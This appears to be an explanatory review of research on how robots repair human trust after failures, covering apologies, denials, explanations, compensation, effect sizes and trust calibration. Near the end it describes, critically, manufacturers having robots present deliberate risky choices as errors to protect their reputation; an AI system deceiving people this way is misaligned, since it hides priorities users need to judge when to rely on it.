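| Strategy | Studies where it repaired trust | Studies where it did not | Studies where it damaged trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
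| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(Their paper on attitudes, from the same year, counted one more study in which apologies had no effect.)

Esterwood and Robert suspected that the studies disagreed partly because they used different failures. In one study, explanations worked less well after more severe failures, so researchers who found that repair didn't work may have used more severe failures. Kim and colleagues plan to test the effect of severity. They expect a humorous apology to work better than an ordinary one after a minor error, but no better, or even worse, after a serious one.

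How well a repair works might also depend on whether the failure reflects on the robot's ability, integrity or benevolence. Research on trust between people suggests that denials work better for some of these than for others, but the two robot studies that compared types of failure found no such difference. None of the 22 studies tested a failure that reflected on benevolence.

Denials also work only when people have some doubt about what happened. A denial worked in the study that described the incidents in audio recordings but failed in the one that showed them on video. The warehouse errors left almost no doubt.

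The evidence on timing is conflicting. Esterwood and Robert concluded that prompt apologies work better than delayed ones, citing experiments in which a robot led people out of a building. However, Romeo, Torre and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, describe an evacuation experiment in which an apology worked when the robot next asked people to trust it, but not straight after the mistake. If that is right, the warehouse robot always tried to repair trust at a bad time.

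A serious weakness of counting studies this way is that a small study can easily miss a real effect and then be counted as evidence that the strategy doesn't work. Explanations have the worst record in the table, with one success in six, but they were among the best strategies when Esterwood and Robert later combined the results of studies statistically.

### How small is the effect?

Esterwood and Robert published that meta-analysis, *Repairing Trust in Robots?*, at the 2025 HRI conference. It covers 22 studies with 3,763 participants. It included only studies with a no-repair condition, so its set of 22 differs from the review's 22.

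Trust repair had a statistically significant but small effect, and apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and that the field needs "to pivot". Esterwood had already called for more effective strategies after *Three Strikes*, as the World Economic Forum (2023) reported.

An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. It is practically significant if it is large enough to matter to someone. With enough participants, an effect too small to matter can still be statistically significant.

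The meta-analysis's abstract describes the effect as small but gives no figure. In an invented example, people rate their trust in a silent robot at 4.0 out of 7 on average, and their trust in an apologetic one at 4.25. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the difference is 0.2 standard deviations, a common benchmark for a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who heard the apology would trust the robot more about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the apology did nothing.

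A single experiment with 3,763 people, half in each group, could detect a difference of just 0.08 points on that scale. Combining separate studies is less precise but can still detect effects too small for anyone to notice at work. In the 2022 warehouse experiment, each error lowered trust in the silent robot by about one point, so an apology that restored a quarter of a point would leave most of that damage in place.

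Esterwood's verdict may still be a little harsh. An apology takes only two seconds, so even a small benefit could be worth having. The overall average also includes weaker strategies that a sensible designer would avoid. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that a denial can be worse than silence in some conditions, and including such results in the average would understate the benefit of a good apology. But a small improvement on silence isn't enough if the aim is to restore trust to where it was before the mistake.

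### Does a real explanation work better?

The warehouse robot's statements were each one sentence long, and its "explanation" gave no cause. Experiments with fuller explanations suggest that these limits matter, and that what the cause is matters even more.

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students follow a partner through two simulated military missions. Half the students followed a four-legged robot and the rest followed a human soldier. The partner's job was to steer them away from explosives, but in each mission one of the partner's instructions led to an explosion a few metres ahead.

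In one mission, the partner then admitted giving bad advice and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had put the student in danger. Students rated the partner on a five-point scale three times during each mission.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
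|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner blamed its sensor, ratings of its benevolence returned to their starting level and ratings of its integrity nearly did, but ratings of its ability recovered only 0.6 of the 1.6 points they had lost. After the partner said it had taken a deliberate risk, ability ratings recovered slightly, integrity ratings hardly changed and benevolence ratings fell further. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot.

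No partner stayed silent, so some of the recovery might have come from walking on without another explosion. But that can't explain why benevolence rose in one mission and fell in the other. What the partner said clearly mattered, and much more than the small average effect in the meta-analysis would suggest.

It is less clear which words improved the ratings. Only the error explanation included an admission of failure, and Kox and colleagues think this may have turned it into an apology. Some students also blamed the sensor instead of the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The improvement in ratings may not have changed what students would do, since they were not significantly more willing to take the partner on another mission after an error than after a choice.

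### What if someone has fixed the fault?

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) inferred trust from people's decisions. Sixteen people each completed 60 medicine deliveries in a simulated hospital, choosing each time whether to send a robot by itself or steer it by remote control. On its own, the robot succeeded 75% of the time, and after a failure it gave one of four messages.

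The researchers assumed that a person's trust was always either high or low. Nobody can observe trust directly, so they used people's choices and a statistical model to estimate both the level of trust and the chance that each event would change it.

| Event | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.10 | 0.74 |
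| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0 | 0.83 |
| Failure, then denial | 0 | 0.88 |

Long explanations were the best way to repair low trust, and denials were the best way to keep high trust from falling. Denials probably worked better here than in the warehouse because people couldn't check them. A robot's claim that nobody had been there to receive the medicine could have been true.

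In one of the long explanations, the robot said that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a staff member had since cleaned the lens. The short explanations gave a cause but no remedy, and they did not repair trust. People may have cared more about the fix than about the length of the message.

Mangalindan and colleagues interpret the messages using a model that Pak and Rovira proposed in 2024 to explain why repair strategies have mixed effects. The model separates "central" strategies, which give detailed and relevant information, from "peripheral" ones, which are simpler and quicker to take in. This suggests the best message could depend on how much attention a person can spare. For example, someone counting pills may take in "sorry" but miss an explanation about a power-saving mode.

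These results don't fit the idea very well, though it is plausible. Mangalindan and colleagues class both the long and the short explanation as central, yet only the long one repaired trust. They also class denials and apologies as peripheral, but these were the best and worst messages for preserving high trust.

The estimates are also rough. Even if everyone had sent the robot every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message if the messages were evenly spread. The difference between 0.10 and 0.04 could come from a few decisions. Each trial also used a robot with a different name, and a promise from one robot gives people little reason to trust the next.

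Still, a successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. By these estimates, three successes in a row would give someone with low trust a roughly even chance of regaining high trust. This fits a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, found that a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust.

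But people have to use the robot to see it succeed. Participants with low trust sent it only about half the time, and when they steered it themselves, their trust stayed low. Esterwood and Robert were worried about this problem from the start. A message that restores little trust could still be useful if it persuades someone to try the robot again.

### Is compensation better than words?

Trust repair may work well enough to use when the robot can offer compensation. In the online experiment in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let people down, either by performing badly or by behaving immorally. It then apologised, denied fault, explained, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort.

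This is stronger evidence than most because the comparison included silence and the failures were repeated. It also covers compensation, which only one of the 22 studies in the 2022 review had tested. Compensation makes up for some of a person's loss, which an apology does not. But while a warehouse robot could easily give back a lost point in a game, it would have little to offer someone whose foot it had crushed.

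### How much of the recovery comes from the words?

Romeo and colleagues concluded that justifications, promises and denials all work, but their experiment shows why comparison with a silent robot is important. Sixty people guided a real Pepper robot through a maze in the next room, watching through its camera. The robot recommended a direction at each junction, and at fixed points it recommended a dead end. It then blamed its sensors, promised to do better or denied responsibility. People who finished in time earned a second shopping voucher.

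People followed 88% of the robot's recommendations in the justification groups, 85% in the denial groups and 83% in the promise groups, with no significant overall difference. They followed its advice about as often after its second mistake as before, and 53 of the 60 said the robot had regained their trust.

These numbers could mean that all three strategies worked or that none had any effect. A robot that is usually right may be worth following in an unfamiliar maze, whatever it says about its mistakes. Romeo and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low and that the mistakes may not have damaged trust much. They left out apologies because people in an online pilot study preferred the other three responses. That is a little unfortunate, since apologies were among the best strategies in the meta-analysis.

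In the master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Delft University of Technology), Guo (2026) put the person and the robot in the same room. Participants built figures from blocks by following spoken instructions from a teammate, either a human or a human-like robot called Navel. The teammate gave correct instructions in the first round and made a mistake in the second.

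Before the third round, the teammate apologised, said exactly which blocks it had got wrong and why, and promised to be more careful. This was a much fuller repair than any in the warehouse study. Trust returned to its original level for the robot but not for the human. However, people had trusted the human more at first and lost more trust after the human's mistake, so the robot had less trust to regain.

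Willingness to rely on the robot also seemed to return to its starting level. But the gap between robot and human on this measure widened again in the final round, so people can think well of a robot and still prefer to depend on a person.

Guo measured the recovery after the teammate had given a full round of correct instructions, and there was no silent teammate for comparison. The repair could therefore account for most of the recovery or very little of it. The correct round probably explains a good share, because successful deliveries strongly affected trust in the hospital experiment.

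Results from real robots may differ less from online results than critics fear. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined studies that compared physical robots with videos, simulations or virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how human or socially present the robots seemed, or in how engaged people were. This is only mildly reassuring for research on trust repair, because the analysis did not compare trust itself and results varied considerably between studies.

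### When should a robot try to regain trust?

A robot should try to repair trust when people trust it less than its performance deserves. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for how well people's trust matches what a robot can do. People waste a useful robot if they trust it too little, and rely on one that will fail if they trust it too much. Kox and colleagues point out that it is sensible to lose some trust in a robot that has malfunctioned.

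The hospital experiment gives an unusually clear example because its scoring measured the loss from misplaced trust. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, while steering the robot by hand always earned 30. At 75% reliability, sending the robot by itself earned an average of 12.5 points, 17.5 fewer than steering it. People who trusted the robot enough to send it alone were therefore lowering their scores, and a message that restored their trust would have lowered them further.

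The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for the two choices to earn the same on average. At 95%, sending it would earn an average of 42.5 points, and the same message after a rare failure would help people. The points don't include the time and effort of steering by hand, which might make a less reliable robot worth using. But where a failure leaves a patient without medicine, an effective apology from an unreliable robot can still do more harm than a clumsy one.

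An unreliable robot still has reason to acknowledge its failures. Silence did worse than acknowledgement in the tangram experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, and an honest account of a fault also helps people decide when to rely on the robot. If it says "My camera can't read smudged labels," a worker knows which boxes to check. A promise to do better next time gives the worker no useful information unless something has changed.

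Designers could also have the robot change its behaviour as part of the repair. Naderi and colleagues suggest that, after repeated errors, a robot should start checking its work, ask a person to confirm its decisions or fall back on a safer method. This could make the next failure less likely or less harmful, so any trust that returned would have a better basis. If apologies do work best when the robot next asks for trust, it could also explain then what it has changed.

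In the military missions, people forgave a robot more readily when it failed because of a weak sensor than when it took a deliberate risk. This gives manufacturers an incentive to protect a robot's reputation by presenting deliberate choices as errors. Doing so would be a more serious deception than encouraging people to think a robot has feelings, because it would hide priorities that people need to know about. For example, a soldier has good reason to think a robot guide less benevolent if it puts speed ahead of safety.

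Robots will sometimes upset people while working exactly as intended, especially if their job is to enforce rules, and then there may be nothing to apologise for. Xin Ye and Robert found that people trust security robots more when the robots explain themselves clearly and enforce rules consistently, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026).

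This differs from the missions, where explaining a choice made the partner seem less benevolent. That partner had put one person in danger to save time, whereas a security robot can point to a rule that applies to everyone. The explanation is credible only if the rule is in fact applied to everyone. If the robot politely explains a parking ban to one driver and ignores the next car, the first driver has good reason not to trust it.
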